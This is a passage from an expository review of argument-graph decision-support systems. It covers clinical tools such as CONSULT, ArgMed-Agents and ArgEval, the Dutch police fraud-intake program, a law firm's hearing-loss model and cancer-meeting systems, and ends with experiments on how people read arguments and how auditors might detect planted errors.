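In Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks, a failed attack disappears, so the arguments for taking and leaving the insulin could both be accepted. Reversing the attack prevents this. Čyras and Oliveira prove that no preferred extension contains two recommendations listed as contradictory, but one could still contain contradictory recommendations that nobody listed.

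Repeating the fourth step of the published example reveals an error that does not change the final choice of light exercise. The example lists reduced pain and fatigue as benefits of not exercising, although under the rules only exercise has those effects, and it omits the benefit of not exercising for blood pressure.

A physician might also object to the verdict. The merged guideline states that a patient with a high temperature *must not* exercise, but only that the patient *should* do light exercise. The method uses the direction of each recommendation but not its strength, so "must not" counts for no more than "should". If the clinician had ranked temperature first, the method would have recommended no exercise. The record includes the ranking and the rules, so the physician can see what to dispute.

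*Assumption-based argumentation with preferences and goals for patient-centric reasoning* (Čyras, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021), a longer version, illustrates the method on realistic scenarios. These can show that the method behaves as its designers intended, but not how often a panel of clinicians would agree with it. Čyras and Oliveira value the formal proofs partly because large evaluations in real clinics take a lot of time and money.

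### A week with CONSULT

*Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making* (Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, 2021) presents a working app, CONSULT, that helps stroke patients manage their own condition. It combines readings from sensors, such as a blood pressure monitor, with the patient's medical record, the UK guideline on high blood pressure and advice from the National Health Service website.

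In one CONSULT example, a patient named Jane is 60, has had a stroke and has high blood pressure. The rules recommend a calcium channel blocker for someone over 55, or a thiazide if the patient can't tolerate it. Jane's record shows that she can't, so CONSULT recommends a thiazide. When she reports back pain, CONSULT builds one argument for ibuprofen and another for naproxen.

If Jane prefers ibuprofen, CONSULT adds her preference to the graph as an argument that attacks naproxen's attack on ibuprofen. The reasons for attacks can also be arguments, so someone can contest the claim that the two drugs exclude each other, as well as the case for either drug.

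Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so it is a questionable choice for Jane. The published extract of the rules allows it unless her record contains a warning against it, and has no rule connecting painkillers with blood pressure. If her record had no such warning, the calculation would recommend ibuprofen without any sign that something was missing, though a pharmacist who read the rules could spot the gap.

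In the pilot, six healthy volunteers used the app for seven days, with a chatbot for about half of that time. They took their own measurements, and the app alerted them when their blood pressure was high. Kökciyan and colleagues conclude that people could use the system over an extended period. With only six healthy participants and no comparison group, the pilot couldn't show whether the advice improved anyone's health or whether the explanations helped anyone notice a mistake. One healthcare professional on the project team had checked the recommendations and explanations. The team planned a study with stroke patients and another in which a panel of general practitioners would judge the recommendations.

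### Agents that argue about exam questions

CONSULT's designers had to write its rules with help from medical experts. Hong, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *ArgMed-Agents*, instead used a language model to supply the medical knowledge, in three roles. A *generator* proposes a treatment by filling in an argumentation scheme: given these facts about the patient and this goal, the treatment promotes the goal, so doctors should consider it. A *verifier* then asks and answers four critical questions:

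- Is there evidence that the treatment promotes the goal?
- Has it caused side effects in this patient?
- Can it achieve the goal?
- Are there other ways to achieve the same goal?

If an answer counts against the treatment, the generator writes a new argument that attacks the old one. When the exchange ends, a *reasoner* passes the graph to a solver, an ordinary program that works out which treatments remain acceptable.

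In one exam question, an 18-year-old woman with a tremor needs a drug to prevent migraine-like headaches. The model proposed valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. It then raised two objections to valproic acid: the drug can damage the liver and harm an unborn child, and it might worsen the tremor. Neither objection had a counterargument, so the solver rejected valproic acid and kept the other two drugs.

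The exam requires a single answer. Propranolol is also a standard treatment for this kind of tremor, which is a good reason to choose it, but no attack or ranking in the graph gives it an advantage over verapamil.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from US medical licensing exams (MedQA) and 300 questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA), which have the answers yes, no or maybe. They compared it with asking the same model directly and with an ordinary chain of thought:

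| Method | GPT-3.5, MedQA | GPT-3.5, PubMedQA | GPT-4, MedQA | GPT-4, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 52.7% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Chain of thought | 48.0% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| ArgMed-Agents | 62.1% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 81.6% |

These gains are much larger than any ArgLLM achieved on medical claims. But ArgMed-Agents calls the model many times for each question, while the other two methods call it once. Without a comparison with a majority vote, like the one for ARGORA, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the arguments rather than from giving an older model more chances to find the answer.

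The team also tested the explanations by training a language model to predict each decision from the record of the reasoning, on 100 of the exam questions. With GPT-4 doing the reasoning, the trained model predicted 91% of decisions correctly from ArgMed-Agents' records and 73% from chains of thought. It scored 95% on records from an older system with hand-written rules. This is evidence on the first audit question, since it measures how well a record determines the decision. No users took part, although Hong and colleagues present the test as a measure of how well users understand the system.

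They also conjectured that the model has made an error exactly when the solver accepts no treatment, which would make the graph useful for detecting errors. But they could identify a reasoning error in only 63% of the cases where the solver accepted none. They don't report how often the solver accepted a wrong treatment, although those errors are more dangerous because nothing flags them.

### Nine graphs from four guidelines

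ArgEval, Dejl and colleagues' system that scores its arguments before it is applied to a patient, has had the most detailed test of this kind. They applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four European, British and American guidelines. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, extracted 179 treatments from the guidelines. The team kept nine, leaving out combinations and any treatment found in fewer than three guidelines. An oncologist agreed that the nine covered the usual single treatments, along with some less relevant ones.

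ArgEval has one graph for each treatment, with conditions on when each argument applies. In half of the variants, the model that writes the arguments follows a scheme that the team developed with a medical expert. According to the scheme, a treatment is recommended if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patient and it is at least as good as any alternative that would rule it out. There are three critical questions:

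1. Is the patient free of contraindications?
2. Do the guidelines show a net benefit for this patient?
3. Is there no incompatible alternative with a better balance of benefit and risk?

The team created 360 synthetic patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. A language model turned each combination into a short description. Pairing each patient with each of nine treatments gave 3,240 pairs, which were labelled "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

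An algorithm assigned the labels using rules that one oncologist helped to write and then reviewed, so a short program containing those rules would match every label. The test measures how closely a system reconstructs one specialist's rules from the guidelines, and other specialists might have written different ones. The patient descriptions contained little except the facts that the rules needed, whereas real notes include other illnesses, earlier operations and contradictory entries.

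The scoring was lenient too. A final strength from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", and one from 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". Dejl and colleagues made the ranges overlap to reflect uncertainty in medicine, but if the ranges include their endpoints, a system that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect score. The team therefore also measured how well each system ranked the nine treatments, which requires giving them different scores.

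The table shows the share of labels matched. The plain models received the relevant guideline passages and the patient's description, and could reason in writing before giving a score. The second row shows a version of ArgLLM that builds a new graph for every patient and treatment.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| ArgLLM adapted to treatments, best version | 86.8% | 86.2% |
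| ArgEval, best of eight variants | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight variants | 44.3% | 62.8% |

ArgEval's best result beat the better plain model by about 14 labels out of 3,240. That result was the best of 16 variants on the same labels, so it is not evidence that ArgEval is more accurate. It does show that a readable graph can come close to a plain model's accuracy on this task. Because some results were low, a hospital would have to test the particular graphs it meant to use.

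The starting score mattered most. Averaged over both models, variants that started each treatment at a neutral 0.5 matched 81% of the labels, while those in which the model also scored the treatment matched 66%. ArgLLM, by contrast, did better when the model scored the claim. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high score in general may still be wrong for a particular patient. The result is good for auditors, because the more accurate variants also leave out the only score given without reasons.

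The scheme's effect was less consistent. It raised the match rate in six of eight comparisons, but in one of the others it lowered the rate from 84.9% to 70.1%. The models' output was partly random, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Reusing the graphs also leaves auditors less to read. The adapted ArgLLM produces 3,240 graphs for these patients, while ArgEval has nine, which an expert could check before the system was used on any patient. The experiment included the patient's sex because it shouldn't affect the treatment. In ArgEval, a reader can search the nine graphs for any condition that mentions sex. With a plain model, an auditor would have to compare the scores for pairs of patients who differ only in sex.

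### Correcting the shared graphs

Dejl and colleagues then took a variant that had matched 80.1% of the labels and tried to improve it by correcting its mistakes on one patient. For this patient, the variant had rightly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it had ranked a longer course and surgery, both unsuitable, above the drug temozolomide, which was suitable.

In the graph for the longer course, two arguments counted against the treatment because the short course is usually better for elderly patients. Four arguments counted in its favour because the longer course suits patients who function well, and these outweighed the objections. The team raised the scores of the two objections and lowered those of the four supporting arguments until the treatment's final strength fell just below 0.5.

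The graph for surgery already contained the right objections. The mistake came from the previous step, where the model extracts facts from the patient's description. It had failed to recognise that surgeons shouldn't operate on a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Someone who looked only at the arguments for and against surgery would not have found this mistake. The team reworded the definitions of two of the facts the model had to extract.

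After both changes, the variant matched 87.8% of the labels over the full set, about 250 more than before and the same as the plain model. This is the best evidence so far that correcting a shared graph can improve later decisions, since a correction to one ArgLLM graph would have changed the result for only one patient.

The size of the gain depends on how the team designed the simulated patients. Half of the 360 patients were 75 or older. The thalamus was one of only three tumour locations, so the second correction was relevant to 120 patients. Tumours there are much rarer in practice, so the correction would help a far smaller share of real patients.

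The researchers also made the corrections knowing the right answers, and no clinician used the graphs. An oncologist would first have to notice that the advice was wrong, then work out whether the error came from a score or an extracted fact. The CAPSULE doctors' lack of interest in reasons suggests that many doctors wouldn't check.

A mistaken correction would affect as many patients as a good one. If a clinician lowered a score to suit one unusual patient, the advice would change for everyone to whom that argument applied. Dejl and colleagues could check the effect of their changes against 3,240 labels. A hospital has no such labels, so before letting staff edit shared graphs, it would need a set of reviewed cases on which to test each change.

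## Systems in use by police, lawyers and cancer clinics

Since September 2019, the Dutch police have used formal argumentation in a program on their website that helps people report online trade fraud. The program uses ASPIC+, the method for building arguments from premises and rules. A London hospital has used a related system in its breast cancer meetings. A British law firm tried the approach on compensation claims but had only a prototype when the developers described the work in 2019.

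### Fraud reports to the Dutch police

The Dutch police receive 40,000 complaints a year about online sellers who take money and deliver nothing, according to *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* by Odekerken, Borg and Bex. Under Dutch law, a seller commits fraud by misleading the buyer through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. Most buyers don't know which facts are relevant to that definition, so they submitted incomplete complaints through the old web form, and analysts had to contact them for the missing information.

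Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, gives a fictitious example. A buyer found a games console on eBay, agreed to have it posted because the seller lived far away, waited two weeks and received nothing. The complaint doesn't mention whether the buyer paid. The program deals with such a text in four steps:

1. It searches the text for fixed patterns of words and turns the matches into observations, such as "the product has not arrived".
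2. The complainant checks these observations and corrects any mistakes.
3. The program applies 43 rules to the observations, which gives arguments for and against fraud and for seven possible next steps, such as accepting the complaint or treating it as a civil case.
4. It works out whether any further answer could change the result. If so, it asks another question. If not, it gives its advice.

The team had first tried to predict the advice with machine learning. This required past complaints with reliable labels, but there were none because analysts had often lacked the time to ask all the relevant questions. The predictions were also hard to explain. Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2018) wanted explanations that make legal sense, for instance that the complainant bought tickets and never received them, rather than ones based on patterns in the data.

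### Knowing when to stop

*A method for efficient argument-based inquiry* (Odekerken, Testerink and Bex, 2019) introduced *stability* as a way to avoid unnecessary questions. A conclusion is stable if no further answers from the person could change its status. The police program uses grounded semantics, so a conclusion can be accepted on the answers so far and still be unstable.

Three of the rules, in simplified form, are enough to show how this works. A fake tracking code is a deceptive trick. A fake payment is also a deceptive trick. There is fraud if the buyer paid, the product has not arrived and the seller used a deceptive trick. For the missing console, the program could proceed like this:

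| Known so far, besides non-delivery | Could another answer change the result? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Ask whether the buyer paid |
| Buyer didn't pay | No | Stop: not fraud |
| Buyer paid | Yes | Ask whether the tracking code was fake |
| Buyer paid, code was fake | No | Stop: fraud |
| Buyer paid, code was genuine | Yes | Ask about a fake payment |
| Buyer paid, code and payment were genuine | No | Stop: not fraud |

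In the fourth row, the program hasn't asked about a fake payment, but the answer no longer matters because one trick is enough. When several questions are still relevant, the program asks the one with the highest priority. The full rules also cover attempted fraud, so the real program might not stop after learning that the buyer hadn't paid.

There are 15 facts the program can ask about. The complainant can confirm each one, deny it or leave it open, which gives 3¹⁵ combinations, or about 14.3 million. Excluding impossible combinations, such as a person receiving a fake proof of delivery without having ordered a package, leaves 5,443,200. Deciding whether a result is stable is coNP-complete in general, so the police use an approximation. Odekerken, Bex and colleagues proved in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (2022) that the approximation never declares an unstable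 result stable. It can fail to detect that a result is already stable, but the only consequence is an unnecessary question.

This calculation takes 1.7 milliseconds on average, so a computer could run it on all 5.4 million combinations of answers in under three hours. An auditor could then list every combination that leads the program to advise against a complaint.

Stability also prevents the writer of a record from deciding a case by choosing where to stop, because the stopping point follows from a definition that others can check. But stability covers only the 15 listed facts, so other facts about the sale can't change a stable result, even if they strongly suggest fraud.

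### Published results from the police system

When the program advises against a complaint, it gives a reason. The designers worked out the smallest sets of answers that lead to this advice and wrote an explanation for each by hand. One explanation is that the case is probably not fraud because the seller is a trusted web shop. The program shows the first explanation that fits, so if two fit, a complainant could disprove the one shown and still get the same advice.

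The list of trusted shops comes from a second police system, which compares suspicious shops with earlier cases and leaves the decision to an analyst. If a fraudulent shop got onto the list, the intake program would also treat it as trusted.

By 2024, people had used the intake program more than 300,000 times. Its advice agreed with the analysts' decisions in about 85% of submitted complaints, and the analysts typically decided without relying on it. Odekerken attributes some of the disagreement to timing, since the police may have learned more about the seller by the time an analyst looks at a complaint. Users polled straight after using the program rated it 4.3 out of 5 on average.

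The 85% figure covers only complaints that people submitted. It leaves out the mistakes that probably matter most, where a victim wrongly received advice not to complain and followed it.

*Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register last changed on 17 November 2025, lists the program as in use. People can ignore the advice and file a report anyway, and the police process every report. The graph therefore determines the advice, but the police decide the case. The entry also says the program can identify the legal rules that led to a question and explain why it skipped another. The police had the research organisation TNO study whether people could understand and use the program, and followed the recommendations on language and design.

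### Hearing-loss claims at Weightmans

Weightmans, a law firm with about 1,300 staff, defends employers and their insurers against claims that noise at work damaged someone's hearing. It receives about 5,000 of these claims a year. The firm and computer scientists at the University of Liverpool built a program to find arguments that might defeat or reduce a claim. According to *Noise induced hearing loss* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019), a prediction alone would have been useless because the firm's clients need to know exactly why a claim is worth challenging.

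The team built the model with ANGELIC, the method also used to model the right to a fair trial. They drew on the firm's specialists, a 35-page guide, a checklist of 18 questions and some anonymised cases. The finished model has three main issues, 20 intermediate nodes and 14 basic factors that the user fills in.

One node concerns whether the employer breached its duty. Any of six failures counts as a breach, such as not assessing the risk, not reducing the noise or not monitoring workers' health. If the user enters none of them, the program concludes there was no breach. This default favours the employer, the firm's client. That is sensible in a tool for finding defences, but a court or regulator deciding the claim would want a different default.

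The specialists reviewed drafts until they were satisfied, and the team tested the program on the sample cases and some others. The specialists corrected details but changed none of the main issues or intermediate nodes. Case handlers helped design the screens, and user tests showed that some questions needed clearer wording. This is good evidence that lawyers can build and understand such a model, but it doesn't give an error rate.

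The developers call the work a feasibility study, and the program was not in operational use. Weightmans was then looking for ways to connect it to its case-management system, and had brought in a software company to extract facts from documents. Staff at the firm also co-wrote *Implementing ANGELIC Designs Using Logiak* with Atkinson, Bench-Capon and others. That paper rebuilds such models in a tool meant for specialists in a field rather than programmers.

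The published account omits the parts of the model that are commercially confidential. The firm's lawyers can inspect the reasoning, but a claimant whose case the firm challenges can't.

### Breast cancer meetings

In many hospitals, surgeons, oncologists and other specialists meet to agree on each cancer patient's treatment. MATE supports these meetings at the Royal Free Hospital in London. John Fox, whose laboratory had produced CAPSULE, helped develop it. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes how such a system can assess the patient's data, including other illnesses, and link each recommendation to the evidence behind it.

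Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012), in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*, audited 984 cases in which the decision support system MATE was used. MATE's recommendations followed clinical guidelines in 97% of cases, while the meeting's recommendations did so in 93.2%, a difference of about 37 cases. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials than the meeting did. The hospital was using MATE routinely at the time.

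The result for trials seems more useful. Checking every patient against every trial's entry conditions is tedious, and clinicians in a busy meeting can easily miss someone who is eligible. The guideline result is harder to interpret, since a program built to apply guidelines should follow them closely, and clinicians can have good reasons to depart from them, such as a patient's wishes. Patkar and colleagues called for further studies of costs and of patients' health.

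A later system, Deontics, also weighs conflicting arguments. *Breast Cancer Decision Support* (Khanbhai, Patkar and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on 208 past patients at Guy's Cancer Centre in London. Deontics agreed with a panel of four specialists on 98% of the patients. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which used machine learning, had agreed on 92% in an earlier study of the same patients.

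The comparison favours Deontics in several ways. The panel knew what both systems had recommended. Deontics used guidelines current in 2023, when the panel updated its decisions, while Watson's recommendations dated from 2020. Patkar is also the chief medical officer of the company that makes Deontics.

The figures for Watson are also inconsistent. Agreement of 92% means 16 disagreements among 213 patients, but the paper also reports 35 disagreements among 165 of the same patients, whose cases were simple enough to skip the meeting. The two counts must use different standards, perhaps because the panel revised its decisions between them.

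Khanbhai and colleagues traced three of Deontics's errors to recurrent cancers, which the guidance didn't cover, and one to a rare type of tumour. In another case, an American guideline recommended chemotherapy and the local one didn't. A reader can correct faults like these by adding a rule or deciding which guideline takes priority. At the end of 2024, Guy's was planning to use Deontics for all its breast and prostate cancer meetings.

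### The cost of writing and maintaining rules

Each of these systems covers a narrow subject, using rules that people wrote or approved in advance. Most of the rules came from an authoritative text, such as a criminal code, a code of practice or a clinical guideline. The police and hearing-loss programs also accept only a short list of facts. These limits make the reasoning easy to check, but someone has to write the rules.

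For the police, this took several years. Article 326 made the rules for fraud fairly easy to write, but the counterarguments were harder. For example, the police normally reject a complaint if the buyer has waited less than five days after the promised delivery date. When the police extended the program to attempted fraud, in which the buyer realises in time and doesn't pay, the experts struggled to decide whether the waiting rule should still apply. They had to work out where an attack belongs in the graph, which isn't obvious without training in logic.

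The developers built a display that showed the effect of adding or removing a fact, and asked the experts about sample cases instead of abstract rules. Odekerken still expects experts to find it difficult to extend the rules by themselves, but Khanbhai and colleagues write that staff can enter guidelines quickly without programming skills. Both could be right, because a guideline already sets out its recommendations and exceptions, while the police had to work out many of their rules and exceptions.

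Rules also go out of date. *Noise induced hearing loss* describes a research group that had just finished a detailed model of a piece of legislation when a major change in the law cast doubt on the whole model. Decisions can change even when the wording stays the same. Britain designed its unemployment benefit for a six-day working week, with an exception for people who worked five days, and the exception gradually became the normal case. ANGELIC's local conditions make such updates easier, but somebody still has to notice that the law has changed.

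### If a language model wrote the arguments

A language model could do much of this writing, but some of the advantages, most clearly stability, depend on a fixed set of rules. The police program can establish that no further answer would change the outcome because it has a complete list of the possible answers. A system like ArgLLM writes new arguments for each claim and could always write another, so its verdict is never stable in this sense. The designer could set a limit, such as two layers of arguments, but reaching that limit would not show that the case was settled.

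The second audit question, whether the arguments a model writes describe what influenced its output, barely applies to the police program, because the program runs on rules that no model wrote. Experts and prosecutors helped develop all 43 rules before the public used them. If a model wrote new rules for each complaint, nobody could review them in time.

There are two ways to use a language model and keep most of these benefits. It could draft the rules once, as in ArgEval, for experts to correct before anyone uses the system. They would have to check the attacks especially carefully, since the police had so much trouble with them. Alternatively, the model could replace only the initial search for word patterns. The complainant would still confirm each observation, and everything after that would work as it does now. The second option seems safer, because people can more easily notice a wrong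 fact about their own purchase than a misplaced attack in a graph.

### Evidence from daily use

Years of operation show that a police force can run such a system, extend its rules and get the public to use it, but they are much weaker evidence that the arguments made a difference. In principle, the police could replace the 43 rules with a table listing the advice for each of the 5.4 million combinations of answers. The table would give no reasons, but its advice would match the analysts' in the same 85% of cases. MATE's recommendations would likewise have matched the guidelines just as often if it had displayed them without arguments.

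Most controlled experiments test a system as a whole, so they can show that it helps but not which part helps. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, had 24 breast clinicians assess cases with and without an earlier program. The clinicians departed from the guidelines 60 times without it and 16 times with it, but they may have been reading the reasons or just following the recommendations. CAPSULE's developers tested the reasons separately by comparing the same recommendations with and without them, and found no measurable benefit.

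The police could run that comparison on a large scale. They could show a randomly chosen half of complainants the advice with its reasons and the other half only the advice, then count how often people in each group went back to correct a fact or filed a report despite being advised not to. Because analysts assess every report, the police could also see how often the people who rejected the advice were right.

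## Experiments on how people read and use arguments

A semantics determines which arguments are accepted, but a person reading the same arguments may judge them differently. An auditor who judges them differently could mistake a correct calculation for an error or miss a real error. Several teams have tested how closely people's judgments match the formal rules, mostly with short invented examples.

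### Answered objections

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and gave each of them 18 short problems. One argument was that Alex's car battery isn't working, so the car will halt. The objection was that the battery is new today, so it must be working. The answer to the objection was that the garage was closed today, so nobody can have changed the battery. Participants rated the first conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true):

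| What participants had read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The argument alone | 5.9 |
| The argument and the objection | 4.0 |
| The argument, the objection and the answer | 5.2 |

Under Dung's rules, the answer defeats the objection and the argument stands as if nobody had objected. The participants regained only about two thirds of their lost confidence, perhaps because the answers were not decisive. On a scale where 4 means "as false as true", a separate group of 18 people rated the objections' conclusions at 5.1 when they read the objections alone and 4.1 after reading the answers. Someone who still half believes an objection has good reason to be less sure of the argument it attacks. Weighted graphs can represent this because an attacked argument usually keeps some of its strength.

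Rahwan and colleagues suggested another explanation, that one objection leads people to think of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, using three online experiments, each completed by about 100 people. When they repeated the original experiment, the average rating fell by less, from 5.61 for the argument alone to 5.21 after the objection and answer. The average was 5.12 when people saw all three arguments at once, which suggests that the surprise of a new objection did not cause the drop. Explaining the general rules beforehand (for instance, that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed) raised ratings before and after the objection, but the drop remained.

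The participants may also have had a different graph in mind. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed Rahwan's arguments to 27 students and 14 specialists in argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the specialists read the one-way attacks as one-way. Most thought the two arguments attacked each other, the ambiguity that Prakken and de Winter had criticised. On that reading the first argument is no longer sceptically acceptable, so participants who gave it a lower rating could have been judging a different graph correctly. A record for human readers should therefore explain the direction of each attack.

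### Graphs on which the semantics disagree

In a second experiment, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared objections that had one answer with objections that had two contradictory answers. In one example, the original argument is that Cody can't escape by flying. The objection is that Cody is a bird and so can fly, and the two answers are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Preferred semantics accepts the original argument and grounded semantics doesn't, as with the follow-up visit that both drugs required. Participants regained about as much confidence in the original argument with two contradictory answers as with one.

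That experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, but Cramer and Guillaume got a much clearer result with arguments they had checked in advance. Their 130 students judged the arguments alone, discussed them in small groups, and then judged them again. Sixty of the students saw the pattern with two contradictory answers. On the arguments where the two semantics differ, their final judgments matched the predictions as follows:

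| Subject of the arguments | Preferred | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| A calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

Grounded semantics is the easiest to audit in other respects, but a program that uses it may label an argument "undecided" when nearly every reader would accept it.

Readers become more cautious when the graphs are harder. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, asked 61 students to imagine looking for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. In each argument, an islander said where the treasure was, and often that another islander was untrustworthy. The students saw the text and a drawing of the graph, and marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided". The 12 graphs had three to eight arguments each.

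Grounded semantics matched 75% of the answers and preferred semantics 68%. But grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student could match it well by choosing "undecided" whenever in doubt. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 answered in line with grounded semantics. The other 27 were closest to a semantics called CF2, which matched 80% of their answers.

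CF2 differs from preferred semantics on some cycles. For the circle of arguments about drugs X, Y and Z, where preferred semantics accepts nothing, CF2 gives three extensions with one drug in each. Many people seem to find CF2's result natural. But Cramer and Guillaume note that CF2 can violate closure, one of Caminada and Amgoud's postulates, when the arguments are built from premises and rules. A designer who chose CF2 because it matches readers' judgments could therefore lose the guarantee of closure, which an auditor needs.

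### Disagreement about the links

*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, also found that people agreed with the formal theory in most cases. These experiments mostly used arguments written to fit a particular graph. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, by Polberg and Hunter (2017), used two dialogues about flu vaccines that were closer to ordinary discussion. In one, a speaker says that hospital staff don't need the vaccine because the virus is only airborne and a mask is enough. The other replies that the virus also spreads by touch.

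Polberg and Hunter recruited people online and stopped each dialogue at five points. At each point, participants rated their agreement with every statement on a seven-level scale and explained the rating. They also said how the statements were related, for instance whether one was "a somewhat good reason against" another.

Participants used more than three levels of agreement, and they saw supporting links that a graph of attacks alone doesn't capture. Both findings favour weighted argument graphs. But participants drew links that the designers hadn't intended, and some were sure that two statements were connected but not how. Correct new information didn't always change their minds. Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory and its results as indicative.

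If readers draw the links between arguments differently, a reviewer who rejects a verdict may be disputing an attack rather than the calculation. A review form could ask about the links separately to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement.

Participants also relied on their own knowledge, which they didn't always disclose. Researchers who test a semantics try to prevent this reliance. In Cramer and Guillaume's 2018 study, one argument based on a news report claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion. The argument was acceptable under all the semantics, but only 40% of participants accepted it, perhaps because they found the story implausible. The later study removed this influence by using an imaginary island.

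In an audit, however, outside knowledge helps readers notice missing arguments. The island experiment therefore tested people mainly on the part of an audit that a program can already do.

### Trust and understanding

Studies of how people use explanations often ask them how well they understood an explanation and how much they trusted it. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, also tested what people actually understood. They analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The explanations listed how much each fact about a patient mattered rather than showing argument graphs, but the results are relevant to any explanation that uses numbers.

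Each participant read about four fictitious patients and the cancer risk that a program called QCancer had calculated for each. The explanations of the risk used one of two methods. Occlusion-1 changes one fact about the patient to a healthy baseline value and reports how much the risk changes. SHAP, a more complicated method, averages the effect of such changes over many combinations of the other facts. Participants saw SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or text.

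| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding, SHAP chart (0–10) | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Own rating of understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Own rating of understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Both groups rated the text higher than the SHAP chart. The public also preferred the text to a chart of the same Occlusion-1 figures, so the format affected their preference. But when participants had to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options, most results were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best result was about 39%, for medical students with Occlusion-1. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard, but the descriptions were simple.

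One fictitious patient, for example, was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a calculated risk of 31.9%. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7% and indigestion by 22.1%. These figures add up to far more than 31.9% because each is the effect of changing one fact while the others stay the same. One of the wrong options in the test treated them as shares of the total risk.

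Users of ARGORA could make the same mistake, because it also measures importance one change at a time.

People did better at finding the most important fact, with 72% of the public and 86% of the medical students getting at least three of four answers right. They could see which number was largest without knowing what it meant.

Trust is an even less direct measure. In the public group, average trust was 5.4 out of 10 for the text and 4.8 for the SHAP chart, but the study didn't test whether people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones. Rago and colleagues also cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues in which doctors' ratings of explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their behaviour. A high score in a user survey is therefore weak evidence that a bank's staff would notice a wrong debt figure.

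### A convincing case for a wrong answer

Arguments can make a wrong answer more convincing. Suppose a bank's system is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and an officer either accepts its answer or chooses the opposite. The invented figures below compare officers who see only the answer with officers who also see a well-ordered case for it:

| | Answer only | Answer with arguments |
|---|---|---|
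| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 82 |

When the officers see the arguments, they accept more of the system's answers, and their final decisions are just as accurate. But they catch only four of the wrong answers instead of ten. Neither a trust survey nor the overall accuracy would reveal this *over-reliance*.

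People can also rely on a system too little. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which British general practitioners saw QCancer's risk estimates. In 26% of cases, the estimates changed how inclined the doctors were to refer the patient, but they reversed the decision in only 3%. The changed decisions followed guidelines more closely. In a follow-up, adding a simple chart of the reasons increased neither trust nor use of the advice. The effect of giving reasons probably depends on who reads them and how much that person already knows.

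One remedy is *evaluative AI*, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023. The system presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. Vasileiou and colleagues consider their own approach similar in spirit. An argument graph suits evaluative AI well because it already contains both sides. The bank could show the officer the repayment history and the debt ratio, and hide the final strength until the officer has made a decision.

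The battery experiments offer some indirect support, because people were less confident in a conclusion after reading an objection and its answer than after reading only the argument for it. Showing both sides may therefore make readers more cautious. But caution reduces over-reliance only if confidence falls more for wrong answers than for right ones, and these experiments didn't compare the two. Showing both sides also doesn't help if the model leaves out the strongest objection.

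Rahwan and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that a program trying to persuade people may do better to avoid raising an objection, even one it can answer. This would give a designer who wanted users to accept more recommendations a reason to hide answered objections. An auditor needs to see those objections because an answer may be wrong.

### Testing whether readers find errors

To answer the third audit question directly, researchers have to put errors into records and count how many readers find and correct. None of these experiments on human readers did this. The 2021 survey *Argumentative XAI* lists 24 methods for explaining systems with argument graphs. It notes that researchers had mostly neglected many of the properties people want from explanations, and gives only two examples of work that considered matters such as trust or how easily people can follow the explanation.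 In 2026, Vasileiou and colleagues still described adapting existing methods of studying people and AI to contestable argument systems as a big open challenge.

A direct test could give reviewers the same loan files with one of three records: the decision alone, a chain of thought, or an argument graph. Some of the records would contain one planted error:

- a wrong fact, such as a car loan that the applicant has already repaid;
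- a wrong link, such as a good repayment history that counts against her;
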